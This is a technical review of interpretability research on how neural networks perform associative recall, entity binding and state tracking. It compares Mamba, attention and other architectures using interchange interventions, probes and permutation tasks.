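All the comparisons so far rest on accuracy. In 2025 a group of interpretability researchers asked whether architectures with similar scores perform recall in the same way, and in January 2026 they revised their answer. They trained small networks of several architectures, mostly with two layers, on about 100,000 sequences, each containing 32 pairs, with a vocabulary of 8,192 items.

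Their test is an interchange intervention. Take a sequence whose answer is 3, and a corrupted copy in which another letter replaces the matching key:

A 2 C 3 F 9 C

A 2 X 3 F 9 C

The second, corrupted sequence has no matching key, so the network no longer gives the right answer. The researchers run the network on this sequence again, but replace the activation at one position after the first layer with the activation from the original sequence. If the network then gives the right answer, that position held the information it needed at that stage.

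| Restored position | What it means if the answer returns |
|---|---|
| Key (C) | The first layer had not yet moved the key. The second layer does the whole retrieval. |
| Value (3) | The first layer had recorded the key at the value's position, and the second layer looks it up there. |
| Query (the final C) | The first layer had already brought the answer to the query. |

The test works because the value and the query are the same tokens in both sequences, so any difference between the two runs at those positions must have come from the key. A return at the value indicates induction, and a return at the key or the query indicates direct retrieval, which takes only one layer.

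Each network's score was the likelihood it gave to the correct answer. Attention reached 100%. Based, which uses a convolution in the first layer and an approximation of attention that takes less compute in the second, reached 98.9%. Mamba reached 90.3%. H3 and Hyena failed, even though H3 had scored 99.8% on the version with ten symbols.

Restoring the value recovered the answer in attention and Based, whereas restoring the key or the query recovered it in Mamba. This suggested that Mamba retrieves the answer directly, and a second experiment seemed to confirm it. With one layer, attention and Based failed at recall, but Mamba reached 96.25% accuracy, compared with 91.25% for two layers of the same width.

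### What happens within a Mamba layer

The conclusion was wrong because a Mamba layer moves information between positions in two steps. A short convolution first mixes each token with the three before it, and then the selective recurrence described above runs. Restoring activations between layers can't separate these steps because both take place within a layer.

In the first version of the work, the researchers varied the width of Mamba's convolution. Mamba failed at recall with a width of 1, which lets the convolution see only the current token, but accuracy jumped with a width of 2, which also includes the previous token. The researchers could not intervene between the convolution and the recurrence, because Mamba's fast code runs them as a unit and does not expose what passes between them.

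Inspecting the model's internals showed that the convolution joins each key to the value next to it, so the recurrence only has to find the joined pair. This is still induction, but both steps happen in one layer, whereas a transformer needs two layers.

A short convolution isn't sufficient for recall, since Hyena has one too and reached only about 30% accuracy. The convolution is also a very simple way to handle the layout used in every recall task described so far, where the value directly follows its key. A component that only looks one place back can join the two.

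### Associative Treecall

The same group designed Associative Treecall to remove the adjacency. A random grammar generates each sequence as a tree of nested phrases. The last token of each phrase is its head, which is the parent of the other tokens in the phrase. The query is one of the tokens, and the answer is its parent.

In the phrase "p q r H", for instance, H is the parent of p, q and r. The query p should return H, which is three places later. The distance grows when a token between them expands into a phrase. The sequence doesn't mark where phrases begin and end, so the network has to learn the grammar during training.

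The architectures used the same mechanisms as on ordinary recall, and Mamba again did well. Its convolution may still have helped, since the grammar's rules had at most five symbols, which puts many parents within three positions of their children. But when the researchers removed the convolutions, Mamba learned induction the way attention does, by storing the association at the value's position for a later layer to look up. The recurrence could therefore join a key to its value by itself, although Mamba had learned an easier solution when the convolution was present.

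The group also tried a question meant to be harder, which asked the network to name the rightmost sibling of the query token. Nearly every architecture scored above 80% at every network width. The researchers suspect this is because the grammar's rules often fix which siblings a token has, so a network can learn the answer without reading the sequence, and because the rightmost sibling is sometimes the query token itself. They dropped the question because it did not distinguish between architectures, and suggested asking for the grandparent instead.

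### Differences that come from training

A network may score low on recall because it can't represent the lookup or because training failed to find it. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, argue that training failures account for much of the gap between attention and its alternatives. They trained more than 3,000 networks, varying the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Attention solved multi-query recall at a wide range of rates, while Mamba and Hyena scored near zero at most rates and near perfect only in a narrow range.

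Arora and colleagues tried four learning rates for each architecture in *Zoology*, which could miss the range that works. With a finer search, Mamba solved the task on sequences much longer than its width, which earlier results had suggested it could not do. Results on copying were similar, but they also depended on the network's shape. A Mamba with 150 million parameters scored 16% with 24 narrow layers and 100% with 12 wider ones.

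Okpekpe and Orvieto also removed components from one-layer networks and measured accuracy on multi-query recall:

| One-layer network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attention | 2% |
| Attention with a short convolution | 99% |
| Mamba | 99% |
| Mamba without its convolution | 98% |
| Mamba without its gate | 98% |

The first two rows agree with the interpretability results, since a convolution provides the step that one layer of attention lacks. The fourth row conflicts with them, because the other group found that Mamba without its convolution fails at ordinary recall. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) therefore describes the convolution's contribution as contested once learning rates are tuned, and calls for an experiment that varies every component at the same state size.

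The two findings may be compatible. In a one-layer Mamba without a convolution, only the recurrence can move information between positions, so the recurrence must have joined the keys to the values. The Treecall result had already shown that it can do this. Perhaps the convolution makes recall much easier to learn but isn't necessary for it, and a network without one needs a well-chosen learning rate. However, the groups used different tasks and network depths, so the learning rate may not explain the whole conflict.

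*Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (2024) provides further evidence that training is the obstacle. It changes only the weights from which training starts. In a state space layer, one matrix determines what a token writes into the state and another determines what it reads out. Giving both the same starting values makes a token respond most strongly to earlier copies of itself, much as a query matches a key in attention. Networks that start this way learn copying and recall more easily.

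Okpekpe and Orvieto go further, claiming that transformers and state space models differ mainly in how they train, not in what they can express. Their own results don't fully support this. Even after careful tuning, Hyena lagged far behind attention in narrow networks, and a one-layer Hyena needed a width greater than the sequence length. They also cite a theoretical result that a network can copy a random string only if its state grows in proportion to the string's length, so some of the gap is a real limit of memory. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) derives how much a simplified one-layer Mamba can recall by choosing suitable weights, including those of the convolution, but a proof of this kind doesn't show that training would find them.

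### Whether an evaluation should count the mechanism

*Beyond Accuracy* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) argues that even when two networks both answer correctly, evaluators should care how they do it. For a task with a well-defined algorithm, it proposes that researchers write down "non-negotiable rules" that any reliable circuit must obey, then test a network against them by intervening on its activations.

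Habibi and colleagues use the example of translating English requests into SQL, a language for querying databases. Each request refers to a column by a synonym. A request might use "url" when the table's column is called "website", and the model should find the right name in the schema, the list of the table's columns. They trained two copies of a small language model, one with the schema in every example and one without. The copy trained and tested without it still got 93.5% of table and column names right on the test set, because it had learned which names usually go with which words.

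They then gave both models 100 pairs of prompts that differed in one word of the schema, and applied three rules:

1. Changing the word must change the model's preference between the two possible answers by a set amount.
2. Restoring the original activation at that word, in a single layer, must recover at least 90% of the change.
3. The layer that works most often across all the prompts must work for this one too.

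The model trained with the schema passed all three rules on 76% of the pairs. The other passed on 59%.

This gives the method little support. A model that never saw a schema during training passed more than half the time, so a pass is weak evidence that the intended mechanism is present. Habibi and colleagues contrast the 17-point gap with the much smaller gap in the accuracy of names. But when they counted only fully correct queries, the models scored 94.0% and 72.1%, a gap of 22 points, so ordinary accuracy separated them better than the rules did. The paper also reports the average difference in sensitivity to the schema as 1.23 in one place and 0.93 in another. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds need calibrating on tasks with known mechanisms, and that restoring an activation can bring back an answer by a route the network doesn't normally use.

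The rules also differ in how much they can justify. The first is safe because a model that ignores the schema can't be right when only the schema changes. The second and third concern where the computation takes place, so a correct mechanism could fail them by spreading over several layers or using different layers for different inputs. Similarly, in recall, every correct method satisfies a rule that the answer must depend on the key, but the one-layer Mamba that answered 96% of queries correctly would fail a rule that the first layer must store the key at the value's position.

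Knowing the mechanism helps predict where a network will fail. If a Mamba model joins keys to values only through a convolution four tokens wide, it should fail when the value comes five places after the key, and a designer can test that directly. But one mechanism need not generalise better than another. In another Treecall experiment, the interpretability group held out 20% of the query and answer combinations from training. Attention, which uses induction, fell from about 96% on familiar combinations to 68% on new ones. H3, which retrieves directly, did badly on familiar combinations but generalised almost as well as attention, and it beat Mamba on new combinations at three of the five network widths.

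## Binding names to attributes: a conclusion drawn from short lists

A model that reads "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" can answer "Who loves pie?" only if it keeps track of which person goes with which food. Researchers call this binding. The task resembles associative recall, with names and foods in place of keys and values, but researchers give it to language models already trained on ordinary text. They can't steer such a model towards one mechanism by changing its training data, so they have to design prompts that reveal which mechanism it uses. Each prompt states its pairs once and never changes them, unlike prompts in which objects move from box to box.

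Until 2025, the prevailing view was that a model finds that pie is in the second clause, then retrieves the person from that clause. The evidence for this positional account came from lists of two, three or seven pairs. On longer lists, the account explains only part of what the models do.

### Evidence that models retrieve by order

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model attaches the same tag, a binding ID, to both members of a pair. Their main prompts stated where people lived, such as Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city one of them lived in. They estimated how the activation at the second country differs, on average, from the activation at the first. They then added this difference to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap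 the tags.

The model, a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, began to pair Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. Its accuracy on the original pairs fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the tags of both the names and the countries restored accuracy to at least 97%, and random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

The tag works more like a label for "first pair" or "second pair", whatever names the pair contains, and doesn't record a token's exact place in the sequence. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the model's position signals so that the two names traded places, its answers hardly changed.

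Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, tied the tag to order more directly. Their prompts listed seven objects and their boxes ("The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and so on) and ended with "Box Z contains the". In Llama 2 7B, they found a direction in the activations along which values rise from the first box to the last. Putting filler words before the list barely changed these values, so they reflect order within the list.

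Dai and colleagues then pushed the activation for Box Z along this direction, and the answer moved down the list. In one example, six equal steps gave stone, map, map, string, watch and meat, skipping the coat, which was fourth in the list. The edit shows that order can change the answer, but it doesn't rule out that the model also uses other information.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) also used seven boxes. They put each object before its box in the list because the question names the box first. Otherwise a model could have answered by finding the question's wording in the list. In LLaMA-7B, they found 72 attention heads that by themselves could match the whole model's accuracy of 66%, compared with 14% for guessing.

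The researchers used interchange interventions to find out what these heads carry. One prompt put a book, a cup and a computer in boxes A, B and C, and asked about Box C. Another put a document, a pot and a cross in boxes X, Y and Z, and asked about Box X. If a head carries position, inserting its activation from the first prompt into the second should change the answer from the document to the cross, the third object. About 70% of the heads in two of the circuit's four groups carried position in this sense.

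The cleanest evidence came from *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025). In its stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the question asks what one of them believes a container holds. In one story, the drinks are beer and then coffee, and the right answer is coffee. A second story reverses the order of the characters and uses new drinks, so the right answer is tea, the first drink mentioned. The researchers took the activation at the last token of the second story and inserted it into the first story.

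In Llama 3 70B, inserting the activation at any layer from 34 to 52 made the model answer "beer". Beer is the first drink in the original story but not the right answer to either story, so the activation must have carried something like "first". Beyond layer 56, the same intervention produced "tea", so the model had already retrieved the answer by then.

| Study | Groups in the list | Item requested | Result |
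|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and Steinhardt | 2, sometimes 3 | Last in its group | Swapping tags reversed nearly all answers |
| Dai and colleagues | 7 | First in its group | Answers moved down the list, with skips and repeats |
| Prakash and colleagues, 2024 | 7 | First in its group | About 70% of heads in two groups carried position |
| Prakash and colleagues, 2025 | 2 | Last in its group | Answers consistently followed order |

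### Three ways to find the answer

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) proposed two more mechanisms in *Mixing Mechanisms*. They wrote all three as causal models, here meaning short procedures with one intermediate value that a researcher can overwrite. Suppose the fourth group in a list is "Tim loves tea" and the question is "What does Tim love?"

- The positional mechanism stores the number of the group that contains Tim, which is 4, and outputs the food in group 4.
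- The lexical mechanism stores Tim, and outputs the food in the group that contains Tim.
- The reflexive mechanism stores a pointer to tea, and outputs tea if it appears in the context.

The reflexive mechanism seems roundabout, since the model must already have found tea in order to point to it. It makes more sense when the question is "Who loves tea?" In these language models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The position of "tea" can hold a record of Tim, but the position of "Tim" can't hold a record of tea, which comes later. Lexical lookup therefore fails, because no record at "Tim" matches the word in the question. The reflexive mechanism gets round this as follows:

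1. The model forms a pointer to "Tim" at the position of "Tim".
2. The position of "tea" copies the pointer from there.
3. The word "tea" in the question finds the earlier "tea" and collects the pointer.
4. The pointer reaches the last token, where the model uses it to select Tim.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the third step in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, by blocking attention. When the answer came first in its group, blocking attention from the word in the question to its earlier occurrence and the token just after that occurrence, in layers 8 to 12, cut accuracy to 6%. When the answer came second, accuracy stayed at 90% even when they blocked attention from the word in the question to all the listed items in every layer. A lexical pointer doesn't require the word in the question to attend to the list, because that word already supplies the pointer.

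The positional mechanism could also answer "Who loves tea?" by finding the number of the group that contains tea. All three mechanisms depend on the content of the question, so the positional mechanism is not a positional shortcut. Lexical lookup is not a lexical shortcut either, because it uses a word's identity to find what belongs with it, which is the intended mechanism in associative recall. As long as no name or food repeats, any mechanism that can reach an answer gets it right, so accuracy can't show which mechanism a model uses.

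### A pair of prompts with four possible answers

An interchange intervention can separate the mechanisms only with a suitable pair of prompts. Suppose the original prompt lists "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and asks about Tim, and the second prompt has the same list but asks about Joe. Inserting an activation from the second prompt would give jam under all three mechanisms, because jam is in the second group, belongs to Joe, and is the second prompt's answer.

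Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore rearranged the list in the second prompt, which they call the counterfactual:

| Prompt | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
| Counterfactual | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

They insert the last token's activation from the counterfactual run into the original run, just before the layer where the model fetches the answer. The original list stays in place, so the new answer depends on what the activation carried:

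- "Group 2" leads to jam, so jam indicates the positional mechanism.
- "Ann" leads to ale, so ale indicates the lexical mechanism.
- A pointer to pie leads to pie, so pie indicates the reflexive mechanism.
- If the intervention has no effect, the answer is still tea.

### Twenty groups instead of two

The main experiments used lists of 20 groups. Most tasks had three items per group, such as a musician, a style of music and an instrument, and the question could ask for any of them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues varied which group each mechanism pointed to.

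In Gemma 2 2B, the positional mechanism controlled the answer when it pointed to the first or last group, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Its share forms a U-shaped curve across list positions. Many of the other answers in the middle came from groups close to the one the positional mechanism pointed to, so the model seems to represent the approximate position there but not the exact group.

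The lexical and reflexive mechanisms made up for this, and how much each contributed depended on the answer's position within its group. When the answer came last, the model relied mainly on lexical lookup. When it came first, where lexical lookup can't work, the model used the reflexive pointer. When it was in the middle, the model used both.

The pattern held in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The study tested only two of the models on all ten tasks, and the other seven on two tasks.

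A list of 20 groups also contains more text than a list of three, and length alone might make positions harder to distinguish. To test this, the researchers padded shorter lists with sentences such as "this is a known fact" until they were as long as the 20-group list. The results stayed close to those without padding, so the number of groups mattered more than the number of tokens. Varying the wording from group to group also made no difference.

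Adding 10,000 tokens of filler to the list did weaken lexical lookup, and the model lost nearly all positional information about the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this could help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of a long text.

### Telling a pointer from the answer

The pair of prompts is flawed because the reflexive mechanism predicts "pie", which is also the correct answer to the counterfactual prompt. If the model had already retrieved "pie" when the researchers copied the activation, they would have inserted the answer itself and mistaken it for a pointer.

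They ruled this out with a counterfactual answer that appears nowhere in the original list, such as "cod" for what Ann loves. The model should output "cod" if the activation contains the word itself, but something else if it contains a pointer, because the original list has no cod to point to.

When the researchers intervened at the usual layer, the model did not answer "cod". This may have been because the model avoids words that are absent from its context, so they repeated the intervention one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer. This time it output the missing item. The activation at the earlier layer therefore held a pointer, at least in Gemma 2 2B on questions whose answer came first in its group, where they ran this test.

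### Combining the three mechanisms

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then built a formula to predict how the model would divide its probability among the 20 possible answers after an intervention. Let p, l and r be the numbers of the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The score of group i is:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) · [i = l] + w_ref(r) · [i = r]

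N is a bell curve centred on group p. Its width σ depends on p and can be larger in the middle of the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive terms each favour exactly one group. The weights w set the strength of each mechanism.

To fit the formula, they ran 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of p, l and r, and averaged the model's probabilities for each combination. They used 70% of the combinations for fitting and kept half of the rest for the final test. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B on the music task, where 1 means that the predicted and actual probabilities are identical:

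| Version of the formula | Answer first in group | Answer in middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, one exact group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| All groups equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula averages 0.95, which the researchers describe as 95% agreement. The score measures similarity between averaged probabilities, so it doesn't mean the formula predicts 95% of individual answers. Assigning every group the same probability already scores about 0.5.

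Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare 0.95 with the 0.44 average of what they call the prevailing view, the version that puts all its probability on one exact group. That comparison overstates the importance of the two new mechanisms, because most of the improvement comes from letting position be imprecise. A bell curve alone averages about 0.76. The results for Qwen 2.5 7B on the same task are similar, with about 0.55 for an exact position, 0.83 for a bell curve and 0.93 for all three mechanisms. The lexical and reflexive terms are still needed, and the table shows that each matters most where the left-to-right argument predicts.

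### What the earlier experiments could not show

The positional finding was correct in its setting. The mistake was to take it as a general account of how language models bind.

The positional mechanism works best for the first and last groups in a list. A list of two has only those groups, and a list of three adds just one in the middle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested every length from 3 to 20 in two models and found that the mechanism weakened for the middle groups as the list grew.

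The questions also hid the reflexive and lexical mechanisms. Feng and Steinhardt, and Prakash and colleagues in 2025, analysed only questions about the last item in a group, where the reflexive mechanism plays little part. In the two studies with seven groups, the answer always came first in its group, so lexical lookup was impossible. Prakash and colleagues in 2024 put the object before the box to prevent text matching, a sensible precaution that also prevented the model from looking up the object by its box.

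Their pairs of prompts had a subtler problem. In the test for position, the two prompts shared no boxes or objects, so even if the inserted activation had held a pointer to the computer, the original list contained no computer for it to select. Of the three mechanisms, only the positional one could have produced an answer from that list. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues later removed the target of the lexical or reflexive pointer from the original prompt, their model used position instead. They didn't test LLaMA-7B, so we don't know whether it also uses reflexive pointers.

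The positional account did fit less well in the seven-group studies, which was a warning. Dai and colleagues reported skipped and repeated objects, as we would expect if the model represented position imprecisely, but their method of editing activations could also have caused these errors.

The newer design repairs these problems with long lists, questions about every item in a group, and pairs of prompts that share enough words for each mechanism to produce a different answer. However, the intervention makes the mechanisms disagree, which never happens in an ordinary prompt of this kind. The mechanism that determines the answer when they disagree may not be the only one at work when they agree. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested some cases of agreement by making the positional mechanism and one of the others point to the same group, and the model chose that group almost every time. This helps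 explain how the model can answer correctly about the middle of a list even though it tracks position poorly there.

### Models with weaker position signals

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) uses the three-way division to summarise research on binding. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) ran the same test, with 20 groups, on 22 models to find out whether the mix depends on how a model represents position. Thirteen of the models use RoPE, a standard way of making attention sensitive to position, uniformly across layers. The other nine are hybrids that vary the position signal between layers or leave it out of some.

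Among answers that fitted one of the three mechanisms, the positional mechanism accounted for the largest share in every uniform model, while either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism did in every hybrid. The positional share ranged from 65% in Qwen 2.5 72B to 22% in the smallest Gemma 4. But the gap between the two groups is small, with a positional share of about 37% in the uniform Llama 3.1 8B and 35% in the hybrid Command R7B, and the models also differ in size and training data.

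For a fairer comparison, Enouen and Galhotra used three models of 665 million parameters that another group had trained with the same settings. One attends to the whole text and uses RoPE in every layer. In the other two, half the layers see only a window of 128 tokens, and one of these two also lacks RoPE in the layers that see the whole text. The figures are percentages:

| Measure | Full attention, RoPE throughout | Windows, RoPE throughout | Windows, RoPE only in windowed layers |
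|---|---|---|---|
| Positional answers | 17.6 | 19.4 | 10.0 |
| Lexical answers | 56.6 | 46.6 | 68.6 |
| Accuracy of a probe for group number | 94.8 | 91.6 | 82.7 |
| Finding one key among four similar ones | 84.6 | 75.4 | 57.4 |
| Retrieving several values for one key | 35.0 | 44.0 | 80.8 |

Removing RoPE from the layers with full attention roughly halved the positional share, while windows alone did not reduce it. The probe results suggest that the share fell because the model represents group numbers less clearly. But they show only that the two changes occur together, and Enouen and Galhotra present the link as a hypothesis.

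They also argue that the change in mechanism explains the last two rows, because a model that relies on content should be good at gathering relevant items and bad at telling similar keys apart. Their data only partly support this. When the same models received further training on longer texts, adding windows alone cut accuracy on similar keys from 82.6% to 57.4%, even though the balance between mechanisms hardly changed. Removing RoPE from the full-attention layers lowered it by another 10.6 points. Most of the loss therefore came from adding windows rather than from the move away from positional retrieval.

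## Tracking a changing state: shuffled objects and boxes

In the binding prompts, each fact stays true once stated. When facts change, a model has to combine the starting situation with every change since. In the simplest form of this task, five objects stand in a row, each token is an instruction to rearrange them, and the network must give the current order after every instruction.

If the row is ABCDE, swapping the first and fourth objects gives DBCAE. Moving the third object to the end then gives DBAEC. Applying the two instructions in the opposite order gives EBDAC, so a network can't ignore their order.

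A rearrangement is called a permutation, and working out the combined effect of several is called composing them. The state is the current order of the objects, and the obvious mechanism for tracking it is to keep a record and update it one instruction at a time. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) chose this task in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* because many others reduce to it, including working out whether a long logical formula is true.

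### Why a fixed number of layers should not be enough

A transformer processes all positions within a layer at once, so a 12-layer network has 12 rounds of computation however many instructions it reads.

Some state tracking needs only a few rounds. With three objects, every rearrangement is a rotation, a swap, or a rotation and a swap together. Two totals determine the final order:

- whether the number of swaps is odd or even
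- the number of rotations modulo 3, where a rotation counts backwards if an odd number of swaps came before it

A network can compute both totals in a fixed number of layers. Rearrangements of five objects don't break down into totals like these, so mathematicians call the group of these rearrangements "not solvable".

Two classes of problems, TC0 and NC1, make the difference precise. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) defines them by the circuits that solve them. TC0 circuits have a fixed depth, a size that grows only polynomially with the input's length, and gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. NC1 circuits have two-input gates and a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0, provided that the precision of their numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length.

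Barrington proved in the 1980s that composing permutations of five objects is complete for NC1, so every problem in NC1 can be converted into it. If a transformer with a fixed number of layers could compose these permutations at every length, all of NC1 would be in TC0.

Complexity theorists generally believe that NC1 is the larger class, but the limit on transformers still rests on an unproved separation. *Ceiling of a Task* (September 2026) stated the hardness of the five-object problem as an assumption, namely that fixed-depth circuits fail at every sufficiently large length. Assuming only that the classes differ would have been too weak, because the circuits might then fail at some lengths and succeed at infinitely many others. The November 2026 proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, doesn't prove the missing separation. Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's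 *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes.

The limit also applies only when one transformer must handle inputs of every length, since enough layers will do for any single length. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), Liu and colleagues showed that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that has a fixed set of states and reads one symbol at a time. The number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the input's length, and for many automata it need not grow at all. They called a computation a "shortcut" if it takes fewer rounds than the automaton takes steps. A shortcut can be right on every input of the chosen length, which makes it a rival solution, like the Fourier method for modular addition.

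### Four algorithms and their signatures

Li and colleagues listed four algorithms that a transformer might use, then worked out what two tests should show for each.

The first test, prefix patching, is an interchange intervention like the one on corrupted recall sequences. The corrupted copy has a different first instruction, and the researchers restore the original activations in one layer, from the first position up to a later one. If the original answer returns, the network still needed information from those positions after that layer.

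The second test trains probes to read the state and its parity from each layer. A permutation is odd if an odd number of swaps produces it, and even otherwise.

| Algorithm | How it works | Prefix patching | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Applies one more instruction in each layer | A prefix stops mattering once the layer number exceeds its length | Length solved grows by one instruction per layer |
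| Parallel | Solves any length in a fixed number of layers | Prefixes matter up to a fixed layer and not beyond it | State and parity both readable from a fixed layer |
| Associative | Combines neighbouring blocks, which double in length with each layer | Prefixes that no longer matter double in length with each layer | Length solved doubles with each layer |
| Parity-associative | Finds the parity in a few layers and the rest by combining blocks | A mixture of the parallel and associative patterns | Parity readable early, length solved doubles |

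The associative algorithm works because grouping the instructions differently doesn't change the result. A network can combine instructions one and two while it combines three and four, then combine the two results. Each round doubles the number of instructions covered, so seven rounds cover 128.

Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 instructions for three objects and another million for five. In most experiments, they further trained Pythia-160M, a small language model with 12 layers, to give the state after every instruction. The sequential algorithm would have run out of layers after about a dozen instructions, so it could not have tracked the state through most of each sequence.

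### The parity heuristic

The trained networks fell into two clusters, one matching the associative algorithm and the other the parity-associative one. This was true for three objects as well as five, even though a parallel algorithm exists for three.

The parity heuristic narrows down the possible answers without following any object. Take the row ABC and these instructions:

1. Swap the first two objects, which gives BAC. This instruction is odd.
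2. Move every object one place to the right, with the last going to the front, which gives CBA. This takes two swaps, so it is even.
3. Swap the last two objects, which gives CAB. This is odd.

Two of the instructions are odd permutations, so the final order must be even, which leaves ABC, BCA and CAB out of six possible orders. The number of odd instructions doesn't depend on their sequence, so a network can find the parity in a few layers. It then has to choose among the three remaining orders, or among 60 out of 120 if there are five objects.

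In the parity-associative networks, some early attention heads attended almost entirely to odd instructions. For three objects, the clearest such head favoured odd instructions at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3% for the highest-scoring head in an associative network. A probe at about the second layer gave the right order a probability of one third, the probability expected from parity alone.

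Li and colleagues caution that the signatures are necessary but not sufficient, since another algorithm could also produce them. The patching results are stronger evidence. In the middle layers of parity-associative networks, restoring a prefix could recover the rest of the answer but with the wrong parity, so the network was handling the two parts separately.

The parity-associative algorithm is correct on every input in theory, but the networks that used it generally failed on shorter sequences than associative networks did. Both kinds of network were almost perfect up to about the length they had trained on, then failed abruptly. In parity-associative networks, the full state became wrong first, while the parity stayed correct for longer sequences. In associative networks, both became wrong together.

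A further experiment lengthened the training sequences in stages. After training on the first 25 instructions, all five GPT-2 networks in the experiment were perfect at that length, so a test there would not have shown any difference between them. The two associative networks could also handle 50 instructions, but the three parity-associative ones could not.

### Steering the network with an earlier task

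Networks that differed only in the order of their training data sometimes learned different mechanisms. Across many runs, architecture and starting weights affected which mechanism a network learned more than size did. GPT-2 models learned each mechanism about equally often. Pythia models usually learned the associative mechanism if they had already trained on ordinary text, and the parity-associative mechanism if they had not.

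Li and colleagues then tried giving networks a different task before the three-object one:

- Predicting only the parity made GPT-2 and Pythia networks parity-associative. It also converted Pythia models that would otherwise have become associative.
- Predicting the next token in artificial documents made of permutations made networks associative every time. Each document mixed a few topics, and each topic favoured certain permutations.
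- Predicting the next token in random sequences of permutations, as a control, had no effect on the balance.

They didn't repeat this with five objects, and they don't explain why the documents with topics discourage the parity heuristic. Still, an earlier task can determine the mechanism even when the final task, network and scores look the same.

Choosing a hard task did not remove the heuristic, because the theorem concerns the whole answer and parity is an easy part of it. A designer could remove it by using only the even permutations of five objects, the set for which *Ceiling of a Task* states its assumption. Every state would then be even, so parity would not help narrow down the answer, and composing these permutations is also complete for NC1. A network could still combine blocks instead of updating the state step by step.

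### Beakers that mostly stay the same

In 2021, Li, Nye and Andreas found early evidence that language models track changes described in English. Each example in one of their datasets, Alchemy, describes seven beakers of coloured liquid and then gives instructions to pour, mix or drain the liquid. Probes on two language models, T5 and BART, identified the contents of 75–76% of the beakers.

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, examined which beakers those were. Each instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so in 62.7% of cases the contents were the same as at the start. In another 24.9%, a beaker that had once held liquid was now empty. A model can predict this from an instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker" without knowing what the beaker held before, so the word "drain" allows a lexical shortcut.

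| Cases | Share of the test | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged or emptied | 87.6% | 86.8% |
| All others | 12.4% | 3.1% |

The probes had almost completely failed on the cases that required tracking. Kim and Schuster don't conclude that the models couldn't track, since the test could be at fault.

Training the same probe on random labels would not have caught the problem. Hewitt and Liang introduced this check in 2019 and called it a control task. Each distinct word keeps the same random label throughout, so a probe can predict the labels only by memorising them. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. High selectivity suggests that the probe is not just memorising labels.

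Even with high selectivity, the Alchemy probes could have provided little evidence of tracking. A probe can score well by reading the model's record of what each beaker held at the start, because the starting contents match the correct label most of the time. Scoring the cases where they differ would expose this weakness.

### Boxes that have to be followed

Kim and Schuster drew up four requirements for a better test:

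1. The final states should not follow patterns that are common in ordinary text, such as eggs ending up in a bowl.
2. No word or phrase should give away a state without the text before it.
3. Any training examples or demonstrations should share few words with the test.
4. A model should not be able to succeed by filling in the slots of an example it has already met.

Their task has seven boxes, each holding up to three objects from a set of 100 that could all plausibly be in a box. The text describes the starting contents, then gives up to 12 operations that put an object into a box, remove one or move one. It ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 2 contains".

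No operation empties a box outright, so the task has no equivalent of "drain". To prevent slot-filling, the test set excludes any starting arrangement that differs from a training one only in the objects' names. In one version, the test uses different names and phrasing from the demonstrations.

Most boxes still don't change in any given step, so Kim and Schuster report accuracy by how many operations affected the box, and separate the boxes that ended up different from those that didn't. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) also reports accuracy by number of operations, since copying the starting description gives the right answer when no operation has affected the box.

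Flan-T5 did well on boxes whose contents were the same at the end as at the start and badly on the rest, because it mostly repeated the starting description. The original GPT-3 did much the same. Of the four models in the main comparison, only GPT-3.5, which had been trained on code as well as text, consistently beat a baseline that guessed among the objects mentioned alongside the box. It listed the contents perfectly more than 25% of the time even after seven operations had affected the box.

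With further training on the task, the older T5 became nearly perfect. The same network trained from random weights almost always answered that the box was empty.

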